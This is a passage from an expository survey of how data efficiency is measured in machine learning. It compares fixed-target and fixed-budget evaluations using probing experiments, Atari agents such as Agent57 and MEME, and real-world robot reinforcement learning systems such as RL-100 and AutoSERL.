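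For example, suppose the losses after one to five examples are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 with one representation, and 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 with another. If ε is 0.1, both have an ε sample complexity of 5. The surplus description length is 1.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 3.3 nats for the first representation and 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4 nats for the second. The second is preferable if the probe has to make predictions while still learning.

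### A noisy answer against the raw data

Whitney and colleagues use an artificial example to show how the amount of data can reverse a ranking. Each input x is a string of d random bits, and a secret string s of the same length picks out some positions. The label is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. If s = 101 and x = 110, only the first and third bits of x matter. These are 1 and 0, so the label is 1.

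One representation is the label, but wrong with probability α. If α is 10%, a probe that copies it is right 90% of the time from the start, and no amount of data can improve on that. The other representation is the raw string x. Each labelled example then gives one equation about the unknown bits of s, and d independent equations determine s. Random examples are sometimes redundant, but the chance that n of them fail to include d independent ones is below 2^(d−n), which is less than one in a thousand when n = d + 10.

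When d = 100, a learner that uses the raw strings is still almost guessing after 90 examples. It can work out the label of a new string only if that string is a combination of ones it has already seen, which has at most a one in 1,024 chance of happening. After about 105 examples, its expected accuracy is above 99%. In a vertical cut at 50 examples, the noisy label therefore gives higher accuracy than the raw data, 90% against 50%, but in a cut at 200 the raw data gives nearly 100% and the noisy label still gives 90%.

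Setting the target at 99% gives the answer most people would want here: the raw strings need about 105 examples, and the noisy label never reaches 99%. At a target of 85%, though, the noisy label reaches the target immediately, while the raw strings still need about 100 examples. Fixing the target therefore makes the ranking depend on the chosen target instead of the size of the dataset.

### Reversals on real data

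Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared the raw pixels with two learned representations. One came from a network trained to classify colour photographs, and the other from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each digit image into eight numbers and reconstruct the image from them.

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
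|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | over 31,936 |

The autoencoder is best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. Its eight-number representation is easy to learn from but probably leaves out details that the probe needs once it has more data. With 60 examples, the ε sample complexity is "more than 60" for all three representations. Whitney and colleagues consider this an advantage, because none of the representations gives useful predictions with so little data, and choosing between them would be premature.

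The counts are approximate because each dataset size tested was about 57% larger than the last, and each count is the first size at which the loss was low enough. A count of 3,395 therefore means that the number needed was somewhere between about 2,200 and 3,400. The raw pixels only just reached the target at 31,936, so with a slightly stricter ε they would have had no count either.

The second experiment used ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. By description length, the lowest of its three layers was best with 461 labelled words and worst with 474,838. The middle and top layers finished with similar losses, 0.08 and 0.09, but to reach a loss of 0.1 the middle layer needed 237,967 labelled words and the top layer needed 474,838. As with BabyAI, the curve is flat at the end, so a small difference in performance corresponds to a large difference in the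 data needed.

Probes are small, so computing these curves took at most an hour on one server, far less time than retraining a whole agent at every dataset size would take.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, object that surplus description length requires effectively infinite data and knowledge of the best achievable loss, which is often unknown. They wanted a measure for fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model is trained further on a dataset that may be small.

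The second part of the objection applies to the version that measures the surplus above a perfect predictor. Whitney and colleagues had already replaced the perfect predictor with a chosen ε, which removes the need to know the best achievable loss. They suggest training a large model on all the raw data and using its loss as ε, so that the target is at least attainable. The method still needs enough data to reach the target. Two of the six representations in their two experiments never did, so the results for those two were only lower bounds.

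Donoway and colleagues replace the best achievable loss with the trained model's loss on test data. The excess description length is the total loss on the training examples, each measured just before the model first learns from it, minus the number of examples times the final test loss. Suppose the total loss on 1,000 training examples is 900 bits and the final test loss is 0.4 bits per example. The excess description length is 900 − 1,000 × 0.4 = 500 bits. If the best achievable loss were 0.3 bits per example, the surplus description length would be 600 bits. The two measures converge when training brings the model close enough to the best achievable loss.

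The new measure, excess description length, always gives a number, but it estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the data, not how much data the model needs. A model that learns nothing might have a constant loss of 1 bit, which gives 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. A model that already knew the task might have a constant loss of 0.1 bits, which gives 100 − 100 = 0. The two models would therefore rank equally.

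Donoway and colleagues designed it for another purpose, to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability a model already has or teaches a new one. They limit it to supervised learning, so it would need further work to apply to an agent that learns by trial and error.

### The same reversal in BabyAI

The agents that Hui and colleagues trained for BabyAI 1.1 show that learning curves cross for agents too. They compared the original network with a version that kept more detail from the agent's view and had extra connections between layers. Both received the same input. On PutNextLocal, the average success rates over ten seeds were:

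| Demonstrations | Original network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| 10,000 | 39.1% | 16.2% |
| 50,000 | 80.8% | 90.6% |
| 100,000 | 93.9% | 99.5% |
| 500,000 | 99.3% | 100% |

The original network is clearly better with 5,000 or 10,000 demonstrations and clearly worse with 50,000 or more. The standard deviations between seeds are at most 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the reversal. Interpolation puts the crossover at about 31,000 demonstrations. The ranking also reverses on PickupLoc, where the original network leads by 65.3% to 53.7% with 10,000 demonstrations and trails by 90.8% to 96.2% with 50,000.

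The modified network needs between 50,000 and 100,000 demonstrations to reach the 99% target, and the original needs between 100,000 and 500,000. A 35% target would have favoured the original network, which reaches it with fewer than 10,000 demonstrations, while the modified one needs more. Anyone who had tested both networks on 10,000 demonstrations to save computation would therefore have rejected the modified one, even though it learns the task with less data. The 99% target gives the more useful answer because an agent that fails most of the time is of little use.

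### When a fixed budget is better

Fixed budgets have practical advantages that don't depend on how easy the results are to interpret. Every method gets a score, even those that would never reach the target. The experimenter knows how long each run will be before starting, whereas the search for a sample count can go on indefinitely. *Benchmarking in Optimization* points out that fixed-budget results are always well defined, since every real computation has a limited budget.

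Sometimes there is no sensible target to choose. *On Constructing Algorithm Portfolios in Algorithm Selection for Computationally Expensive Black-box Optimization* (2024) concerns problems that allow only a small number of evaluations. It acknowledges that fixed-budget results are hard to interpret quantitatively, but uses them because the attainable quality is difficult to know in advance. Without that knowledge, one could choose a target so hard that there are no runtimes to compare, or so easy that it doesn't separate the methods.

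Fixing the target also requires an arbitrary choice, as the parity, Muon and PutNextLocal examples show, but the choice is of a level of performance instead of an amount of data. This is an improvement when someone can justify the level. A product designer may know what error rate users will accept, and can then ask which method reaches it with the fewest labels. If nobody can add to the dataset, it is natural to hold the amount of data constant, and Whitney and colleagues agree that validation accuracy is a reasonable measure in that case. BabyAI was meant for people who could always give another demonstration but would not accept an unreliable assistant, so a fixed target suited its purpose.

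An experimenter who knows neither the budget nor the required performance can report both dimensions. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) describes the standard tool for this in optimisation, the empirical attainment function, which gives the share of runs that reached quality z or better within budget t, for every z and t. Users can then apply their own target or budget. For a learning agent, this would mean publishing the success rate of every seed at every dataset size. Hui and colleagues come close by reporting averages and standard deviations at five sizes, which made it possible to find the crossing on PutNextLocal.

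## Atari: game frames needed to pass the human baseline

Reinforcement-learning researchers have used both fixed targets and fixed budgets on Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets a program play games made for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent sees the screen and the score, and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. The usual test suite has 57 games, from simple ones like Pong to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms full of traps. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) tested whether one network design could learn all 57 games with the same settings.

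### The tester's score

The target is a human score for each game. It goes back to the 2015 paper on DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning agent. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, and the average became the human score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula that puts different games on one scale:

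human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score).

Random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. An agent passes the human baseline in a game when it scores above 100%.

A score of 100% is far below the best that people can do, though papers often describe it as average human performance. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) call it a beginner baseline in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They found that human world records have a median of about 4,400% on this scale. In Centipede, a player who holds the joystick up and to the right and fires in every frame can score 12,890, more than the tester's 11,963.

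The human baseline is much harder to pass in some games than in others. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates and loses five seconds for each one missed. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives scores of −17,098.1 for random play, −4,336.9 for the human and −3,272 for perfect play. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human is 100%, perfect play would get only 108%, so passing the baseline takes nearly perfect skiing. In Breakout, the human score is about 30, and an agent has since reached 831.

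Scores also depend on the time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in games where a good agent never dies, such as Atlantis, the score grows roughly in proportion to playing time. An agent given 30 minutes can then score about six times as much as an equally good agent given five.

There are also two sets of human scores. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, reproduces the 2015 figures for 26 games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits its human scores to the same 2015 paper, but they differ from Kielak's. For Assault, the human score is 1,496 in Kielak and 742 in the 2026 paper, so an agent that scores 1,000 passes only the 2026 baseline. For Seaquest, the human scores are 20,182 and 42,054.7, respectively.

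### From 78 billion frames to 390 million

By 2019, the best agents far exceeded the baseline in most games but learned almost nothing in a few. MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, passed the baseline in 51 games. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but no better than random play in Venture, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points.

Agent57 was the first agent to pass the human baseline in all 57 games. It gives itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it can learn before it scores any points. It learns 32 ways of playing, from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a controller chooses among them based on their recent scores.

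Agent57 passed the baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames per game. The other six took longer, with Skiing the last at 78 billion frames. The console shows 60 frames a second, so that is about 41 years of continuous play. Even then, Agent57 often played well below the level of the best humans. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that its median score was about 44% on a scale where the human world record is 100%.

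*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, a modified version of Agent57 that passed the human baseline in every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. MEME uses each recorded stretch of play to train all of its ways of playing, whereas Agent57 trained only the one that had produced it. MEME also reuses its recorded play more often, and other changes keep learning stable at this speed.

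MEME plays many copies of a game at once, at a combined rate of about 13,000 frames a second. Collecting 390 million frames therefore takes a little over eight hours. Each action lasts four frames, so 390 million frames is 97.5 million actions.

### Where the factor of 200 comes from

The "200x" in the title is 78 billion divided by 390 million, the numbers of frames Agent57 and MEME each needed to pass the baseline in their slowest games. Agent57's slowest game was Skiing, where MEME needed only about 108 million frames, 721 times fewer. MEME was slowest in games that are hard to explore. After 200 million frames, its average score was still below the baseline in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye.

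Kapturowski and colleagues also compared the agents game by game. The reduction in frames ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a mean of 63-fold and a median of 35-fold. Without Skiing, the mean for the other 56 games is about 51-fold.

An invented example with four games shows how much the choice of summary matters:

| Game | Old agent (millions of frames) | New agent (millions of frames) | Saving |
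|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 20 times |
| C | 3,000 | 300 | 10 times |
| D | 60,000 | 100 | 600 times |

Comparing the slowest games gives a saving of 60,000 ÷ 300 = 200 times, and dividing the total frames gives 139. The mean saving across the games is 160 and the median is 15. Another method is to average the share of the old agent's frames that the new agent needs. The shares are 10%, 5%, 10% and 0.17%, and their mean of about 6.3% corresponds to a saving of 16 times. The game with the largest improvement accounts for most of the mean saving, but the mean share depends mostly on the games that improved least.

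The slowest game matters to someone who trains on all the games in parallel and has to wait for the last one, and the total matters to someone who pays for every frame. The median is the best guide to what a researcher can expect on a typical game, and for MEME it shows a 35-fold reduction in frames rather than a 200-fold one.

The choice of summary statistic can also change which agent looks best at a fixed budget. After 200 million frames, MEME had passed the baseline in 54 games, Muesli in 52 and MuZero in 49. But MEME's median score was 848%, lower than Muesli's 1,077% and MuZero's 1,006%. A median doesn't show how badly an agent does in its worst games, and those are the scores Agent57 and MEME were designed to improve.

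### What the count leaves out

MEME uses the same settings for all 57 games but trains a separate network for each, with no data from the others. The 390 million frames are therefore the most any single game needed, not the total. If 54 games took 200 million frames each and the other three took 390 million each, the whole suite would take about 12 billion frames, or just over six years of play. This is an upper limit, since MEME passed the baseline in many games much sooner.

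The count also leaves out the frames used for tuning. Kapturowski and colleagues chose MEME's settings using eight games, including Skiing, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. They used the same eight to test how much each part of the agent contributed, running each game three times for a billion frames each time. Testing one variation took 24 billion frames, about 60 times the headline figure. Results on the other 49 games are better evidence of what the agent can do without further tuning.

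The original games are deterministic, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. To prevent this, many researchers use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. With sticky actions, MEME's count rose to 505 million frames, or 97 days of play.

That figure depends on an average over five runs, which can hide failures. In Pitfall! with sticky actions, MEME averaged 7,821 points after a billion frames, with a standard deviation of 16,817. One run near 38,000 and four near 300 would produce those figures. The average passes the human score of about 6,464, but most runs probably don't, so MEME might have failed a stricter test that required a majority of runs to pass.

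### The 100,000-step benchmark

Other research fixes the amount of play and compares scores. The Atari 100k benchmark, introduced in 2019, allows 100,000 actions per game in 26 games. At four frames per action, that is 400,000 frames, about a thousandth of what MEME needed for its slowest game. It amounts to just under two hours of play, which is close to the tester's practice time.

Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy. They also say it is unclear whether an agent could learn some of the other games from scratch in that time. Of the ten games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues called especially challenging, only Freeway, Pong and Private Eye are among the 26. In Private Eye, no agent in Kielak's comparison scored more than 100 points, while the human scored 69,571.

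The small budget does make experiments practical for more researchers. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), training took about 3.5 hours per game.

Early results on the benchmark also showed that a weak baseline can exaggerate progress. The benchmark's creators introduced it alongside SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the game and trains on its own predictions. SimPLe did much better than Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. But Rainbow normally updates its network only once every four actions, a setting chosen for much larger datasets. Kielak argued that SimPLe's advantage came mainly from making more updates per action, and tested this by having Rainbow update eight times after each one.

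The retuned Rainbow beat SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and lost in the other 13. It trained within 24 hours, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. In Freeway, where SimPLe had reported its largest gain in data efficiency, Rainbow scored 25 and SimPLe 16.7. As with BabyAI and the AdamW optimiser, much of the newer method's apparent improvement disappeared once someone tuned the older method for the test.

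Kielak also turned the fixed-budget results into a fixed-target comparison. He took SimPLe's score after 100,000 actions in each game as the target and measured how many actions Rainbow needed to reach it. He stopped Rainbow at 500,000 actions, so the results for its slowest games are only lower bounds.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several agents now average close to or above 100% after two hours of play, but they may not pass the baseline in most games. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a mean of 125% for DreamerV3, which, like SimPLe, learns partly from imagined play. The first nine games in alphabetical order show how such an average can arise. The percentages use the newer set of human scores.

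| Game | Human score | DreamerV3's score | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,127.7 | 1,118 | 13% |
| Amidar | 1,719.5 | 97 | 5% |
| Assault | 742.0 | 683 | 89% |
| Asterix | 8,503.3 | 1,062 | 10% |
| Bank Heist | 753.1 | 398 | 52% |
| Battle Zone | 37,187.5 | 20,300 | 52% |
| Boxing | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 10 | 29% |
| Chopper Command | 7,387.8 | 2,222 | 21% |

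The mean of these nine scores is 106%, but DreamerV3 passes the baseline only in Boxing. The median is 29%.

To limit the effect of games like Boxing, many researchers now report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) uses it to compare BBF, an agent with a large network, with a version that averages the predictions of five such networks. With five runs per game, the interquartile mean was 84% for BBF and 96% for the five-network version. Both learned from two hours of play, but the five-network version used about eight times as much computation, so its gain came mainly from the extra computation. A single network of similar total size scored 72%, lower than the original BBF, and used 14 times as much computation as BBF. To save computation,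 Feigenbaum and colleagues made fewer updates per action than BBF's best published version does, so neither BBF nor the five-network version ran at its best settings.

Other methods search ahead before each move. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) calls one of these, EfficientZero V2, the best agent on the benchmark at the time. Researchers have also begun to share learning between games. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports 110.4% for a single model that covers all the games, close to the 114.2% it measured for STORM, an earlier agent.

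Recent work on larger amounts of play also mostly reports scores after a fixed number of frames, so it is hard to tell whether any agent has improved on MEME's 390 million frames. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares agents after 200 million frames. In Amidar, its agent scored 14,387, about twice MEME's 7,280. Both scores are above the human score of about 1,720, so they don't show which agent passed it in fewer frames.

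The hardest games remain difficult for agents that learn from a single copy of the game. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested their agent, Wayfarer, on the ten challenging games for 200 million frames each, with sticky actions. Wayfarer learns skills on its own, such as crossing a room, and can choose a whole skill as a single action. Its median score was 69% and its interquartile mean was 65%. Neither Wayfarer nor the three agents they compared it with scored above zero in Pitfall!. MEME had passed the baseline in 54 of the 57 games, and so in at least seven of these ten, with the same number of frames and sticky actions. However, it collected its frames from dozens of copies at once.

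Pretrained models offer a different way to reduce the amount of play. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 20 Atari games. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest. Agents trained on each game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible.

Writing a program to play the game may work better than choosing each move directly. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, the coding agent Codex wrote and repeatedly improved programs for all 57 games. After about a million steps, their median human-normalised score was far above that of standard reinforcement-learning agents with the same amount of play. The results varied a lot between games, and the median doesn't show whether the programs passed the baseline in the hardest ones.

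## Robots: practice and demonstrations needed for reliable manipulation

A simulator can produce thousands of Atari frames a second, but a robot arm has to practise in real time. In RL-100, a robot-training system from 2025, an average attempt at a task took about 46 seconds. At that pace, the million or so episodes that the 2019 BabyAI agent needed for GoToLocal would take about a year and a half without a break. Someone often has to be there to put the objects back, stop the arm before it damages something, and judge whether each attempt succeeded.

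Robots also need high success rates to be useful. A robot that folds 500 boxes a day and fails one time in ten leaves 50 bad boxes for a person to find and fix. Users therefore want to know how much practice and help a robot needs before it almost never fails. Researchers have measured this in demonstrations, episodes, minutes and human-controlled steps, and a method that needs little of one can need a lot of another.

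### Practice with a person at the controls

Much recent work builds on HIL-SERL, a method that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. In its predecessor, SERL, the robot started from demonstrations and then practised by reinforcement learning alone. In HIL-SERL, a person watches the practice, takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for a collision, and hands back control. The system stores these corrections alongside the demonstrations and keeps training on both. One robot learned "Jenga whipping", which Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes as using a whip to knock a single block out of a tower.

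HIL-SERL's corrections resemble BabyAI's interactive experiment, except that the operator has to notice each failure as it happens. The operator therefore has to watch all of the practice, even if the corrections take up only part of it.

### Three stages of training in RL-100

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) credit HIL-SERL with perfect success rates on a range of tasks, but point out that most of its tests were short tabletop tasks with restricted wrist movements. Their own eight tasks include folding a crumpled towel with two arms, unscrewing a nut with a robotic hand, and folding a sheet of cardboard into a box.

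Training has three stages. First, people steer the robot through demonstrations, and a network learns to imitate them. In the second, offline stage, the system improves this network using only recorded attempts, and accepts a change only if a learned model of the task predicts a gain of at least 5%. The robot then runs the improved network, the system adds the new attempts to the recordings, and the cycle repeats. In the final, online stage, the network learns directly from the robot's latest attempts.

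| Task | Demonstrations | Offline-stage attempts | Online attempts | Hours, all stages | Success after imitation | Success after offline stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 100 | 821 | 763 | 17.5 | 64% | 90% |
| Bowling | 100 | 249 | 213 | 6.5 | 80% | 88% |
| Pouring | 64 | 741 | 129 | 9.3 | 48% | 92% |
| Towel folding | 400 | 896 | 654 | 24.5 | 68% | 94% |
| Unscrewing | 31 | 467 | 288 | 8.0 | 70% | 94% |
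| Placing an orange in a juicer | 80 | 642 | 750 | 24.5 | 88% | 94% |
| Removing the squeezed orange | 29 | 149 | 240 | 7.0 | 76% | 86% |
| Box folding | 200 | 608 | 186 | 15.3 | 48% | 96% |

The imitation figures come from a separate baseline called DP3. After the online stage, the robot succeeded in every test on every task.

These figures add up to 1,004 demonstrations, 7,796 practice attempts and 112.6 hours. The paper's main text gives lower totals, 804 demonstrations and under 100 hours, which match the table if box folding is excluded. The project page for *RL-100* lists box folding as a new task for the first round of review, so the totals in the text probably predate it.

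Lei and colleagues use online practice only to raise success from about 90% to above 99%. They consider it the most demanding stage on real hardware because it requires tuning, resets and approvals. Recorded attempts are enough to fix the common failures. The remaining failures are rare, so the robot has to run its current network many times to encounter them.

This last step, the online stage, still accounted for 41% of the attempts after the demonstrations, and on both orange tasks it took more attempts than the offline stage. Averaged over the tasks, the offline stage raised success from 67.8% to 91.8% in 6.8 hours, or about 17 minutes per percentage point. The online stage took 5.3 hours to add the last 8.2 points, or about 39 minutes per point.

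The human effort also depends on whether supervision is counted. Recording the demonstrations took 15.5 hours, 14% of the total. On every task except pushing the T-shaped block, a person also watched the practice and pressed a key when an attempt succeeded, which adds about 82 hours of supervised practice.

In the final tests, RL-100 succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. Of these, 450 used a network that refines each action in several steps, and 550 used a faster version that produces each action in one step. The 1,000 attempts do not include the fast version removing the squeezed orange, a task in which the gripper has to work in a tight, slippery space. Lei and colleagues judged that the fast version's sensitivity to noise made that test unsafe.

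The juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure or any retraining. This is good evidence that it works outside the laboratory, but how strong the evidence is depends on how many glasses the robot made, and the paper reports only the hours. At one glass every three minutes, it would have made 140. The lever press was a recorded motion, so the learned parts were placing and removing the orange. After the offline stage alone, the robot would have completed both steps about 81% of the time (0.94 × 0.86), which is too unreliable for a public stall.

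The robot succeeded less often when the task changed. It folded towels of unfamiliar shapes 80% of the time. When Lei and colleagues gave it a new container to pour from, it succeeded 60% of the time, even after one to three hours of extra training.

### Replacing the operator with one demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, aim to remove HIL-SERL's operator. They identified the situations in which an operator has to step in, and wrote geometric rules to handle them using a single recorded demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, has three rules:

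- **Staying near the path.** A window slides along the recorded path during each attempt. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from every point in the window, the system moves it to the nearest one, unless that would take it backwards.
- **Getting unstuck.** If the arm makes almost no progress along the path for 20 steps while near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration that brings it into stable contact.
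- **Ending the help.** Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system turns off both kinds of help for the rest of training.

The last rule matters because the demonstration may not be the best way to do the task. When Liu and colleagues left the help on while training a robot to open a drawer, the robot's performance peaked and then declined. With the rule in place, the robot learned to insert a plug in 54 steps, while the demonstration took 99.

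AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of the six tasks, with the automatic help turned off during testing. Liu and colleagues also measured how long HIL-SERL took to reach the same score, and how often SERL succeeded after the same training time as AutoSERL. HIL-SERL and SERL both started with 20 demonstrations.

| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50/50 | HIL-SERL, minutes to 50/50 | SERL's score after AutoSERL's time |
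|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 20/50 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0/50 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0/50 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6/50 |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0/50 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0/50 |

AutoSERL needed 154 minutes for the six tasks and HIL-SERL needed 237. SERL's low scores show that demonstrations and unaided practice were not enough in the time available, so the automatic corrections improved the results.

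AutoSERL replaces the operator's steering, but a person still labelled each attempt as a success or failure, chose the two recovery points on the path, and set the distance thresholds. Changing either threshold worsened learning on the power plug insertion task, and the 8 minutes do not include the time spent testing such settings.

The main tests were also easier because the objects started in the same positions every time. Simply replaying the demonstration might work quite often under those conditions, but the paper doesn't report how often. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the starting position of the power plug by up to 3 cm in each direction, and AutoSERL again learned faster than SERL.

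Another group, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), got weaker results with AutoSERL in *UniIntervene++*, where they trained it on five tasks, including wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. It succeeded in 73.7% of tests on average, and people controlled the robot for 14.3% of the training steps. On USB insertion, the only task the two studies share, it succeeded 88.3% of the time. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed without catching it. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the recorded path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring. One demonstration is more likely to be enough when the main difficulty is following a path than when the robot has to recover from many kinds of mistake.

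### Minutes, episodes and human-controlled steps

With Lin and colleagues' system, UniIntervene++, a human controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL on the same tasks. The system learns when to let the robot's network act, when to guide the arm along a demonstration, and when to run a program written around the structure of the task. The program uses estimates of the objects' positions and can, for example, reopen the gripper and try again.

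The robot still received a lot of help, with people and automatic helper programs controlling 56% of the training steps. The programs controlled almost all of those. When Lin and colleagues removed the programs, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. Counting only human-controlled steps leaves out the work of preparing the programs and getting them to recognise the objects.

The count also leaves out the time an operator spends on standby. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But the system's safety relied on someone being able to take over, so an operator may have had to stay nearby throughout.

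The percentage of steps under human control can also mislead when training times differ, since 10% of ten hours is more work than 50% of one hour. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the percentage and the training time for its method, PACT, which gives less credit to the actions that led up to a human correction, even if the attempt eventually succeeded. On average, people controlled 32.3% of steps during 63 minutes of training with PACT, and 47.1% during 81 minutes with HIL-SERL. Multiplying the percentage by the training time for each task, then averaging across tasks, gives about 24 minutes of human control with PACT and 40 with HIL-SERL. PACT also succeeded more often, 82.5% of the time compared with 58.0%.

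A count of practice episodes can leave out a much larger amount of pretraining data. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, raised success on four tasks from about 30% to 90% within 200 episodes, far fewer than RL-100's average of about 970 practice attempts per task. Their model, VLAC, estimates from camera images whether the robot is making progress, so the robot gets feedback throughout an attempt instead of only at the end. VLAC learned to do this from about 3,000 hours of human data and 1,200 hours of robot data. In those 4,200 hours, RL-100 could learn about 300 tasks from scratch. This comparison overstates VLAC's disadvantage, because its pretraining can serve many tasks and most of it did not occupy a robot. But someone who wants to teach a robot a single task and has no pretrained model must count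 the pretraining data as well as the 200 episodes.

| Method | Demonstrations per task | Practice per task | Steps under human control | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-100 | 29–400 | 4.5–23 hours | – | 100% |
| AutoSERL (original tests) | 1 | 8–45 minutes | – | 100% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | 29–131 minutes | 0.77% | 89.7% |
| PACT | 20 | 21–122 minutes | 32.3% | 82.5% |
| VLAC | – | up to 200 episodes | – | about 90% |

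A dash means that the study gives no comparable figure. The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the methods. RL-100 averaged 12 hours of practice, about 28 times AutoSERL's 26 minutes, but its tasks included handling a crumpled towel, which looks different in every attempt, while AutoSERL's plugs and hooks mostly stayed in the same place.

Robot time also depends on the number of robots. If ten robots practise for an hour and share what they learn, the developers wait one hour but use ten robot-hours. Similarly, towel folding in RL-100 took 24.5 hours on two arms, which is 49 arm-hours.

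Other developers are trying to shorten practice on the robot or avoid it. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, describes a method that refines delicate movements, such as fitting a screwdriver to a tiny screw, with minutes or hours of real-world experience. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no additional real-world practice to improve robots that have already learned from real-world data. A fair comparison would therefore have to include the original data and the computation as well as any additional robot time.

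### The same method in four laboratories

HIL-SERL's results as a baseline show how hard it is to compare figures between studies. It reached 50 out of 50 on all six tasks in the AutoSERL study, but averaged 83.7% in Lin and colleagues' tests and 58.0% in the PACT study. It averaged 5% in *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with a new method on five tasks, including routing two cables and assembling gears. HIL-SERL never succeeded on two of those tasks, and its best result was 16.7%.

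The results differ partly because the AutoSERL study trained HIL-SERL until it scored 50 out of 50, for up to 70 minutes, while the *ReF-HIL* study tested it after a fixed, limited amount of training. The tasks, robots and settings also differed. As with BabyAI and the AdamW optimiser, researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully than the baseline. A claim that a new method is twice as fast as HIL-SERL is therefore little help in predicting how long either would take in another laboratory.

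### Small tests and claims of perfection

Physical tests are slow, so most robot studies use far fewer than the 299 consecutive successes needed to support a success rate above 99%. The same calculation gives the success rate that a shorter perfect run supports at 95% confidence:

| Test result | Supported success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | above 74% |
| 20 out of 20 | above 86% |
| 50 out of 50 | above 94% |
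| 100 out of 100 | above 97% |
| 250 out of 250 | above 98.8% |

A robot that fails one time in five would still succeed on all ten attempts in a ten-attempt test about 11% of the time. RL-100's longest test, 250 towels in a row, is still slightly too short to show a 99% success rate. Most of its other tests had 50 attempts, as did all of AutoSERL's.

Pooling RL-100's 1,000 successes supports an average success rate above 99.7%, weighted by the number of attempts. This is strong evidence for the training method across these tasks, but the average could hide a weaker result on one of them. Pooling could also hide a task where online practice helped little. Across the eight tasks, the robot failed 33 times in 400 attempts before the online stage and never in 450 afterwards, so chance can't explain the overall improvement. On box folding alone, it went from 48 successes in 50 attempts to 50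 in 50, but if its true success rate had stayed at 96%, it would still have had a 13% chance of a perfect score.

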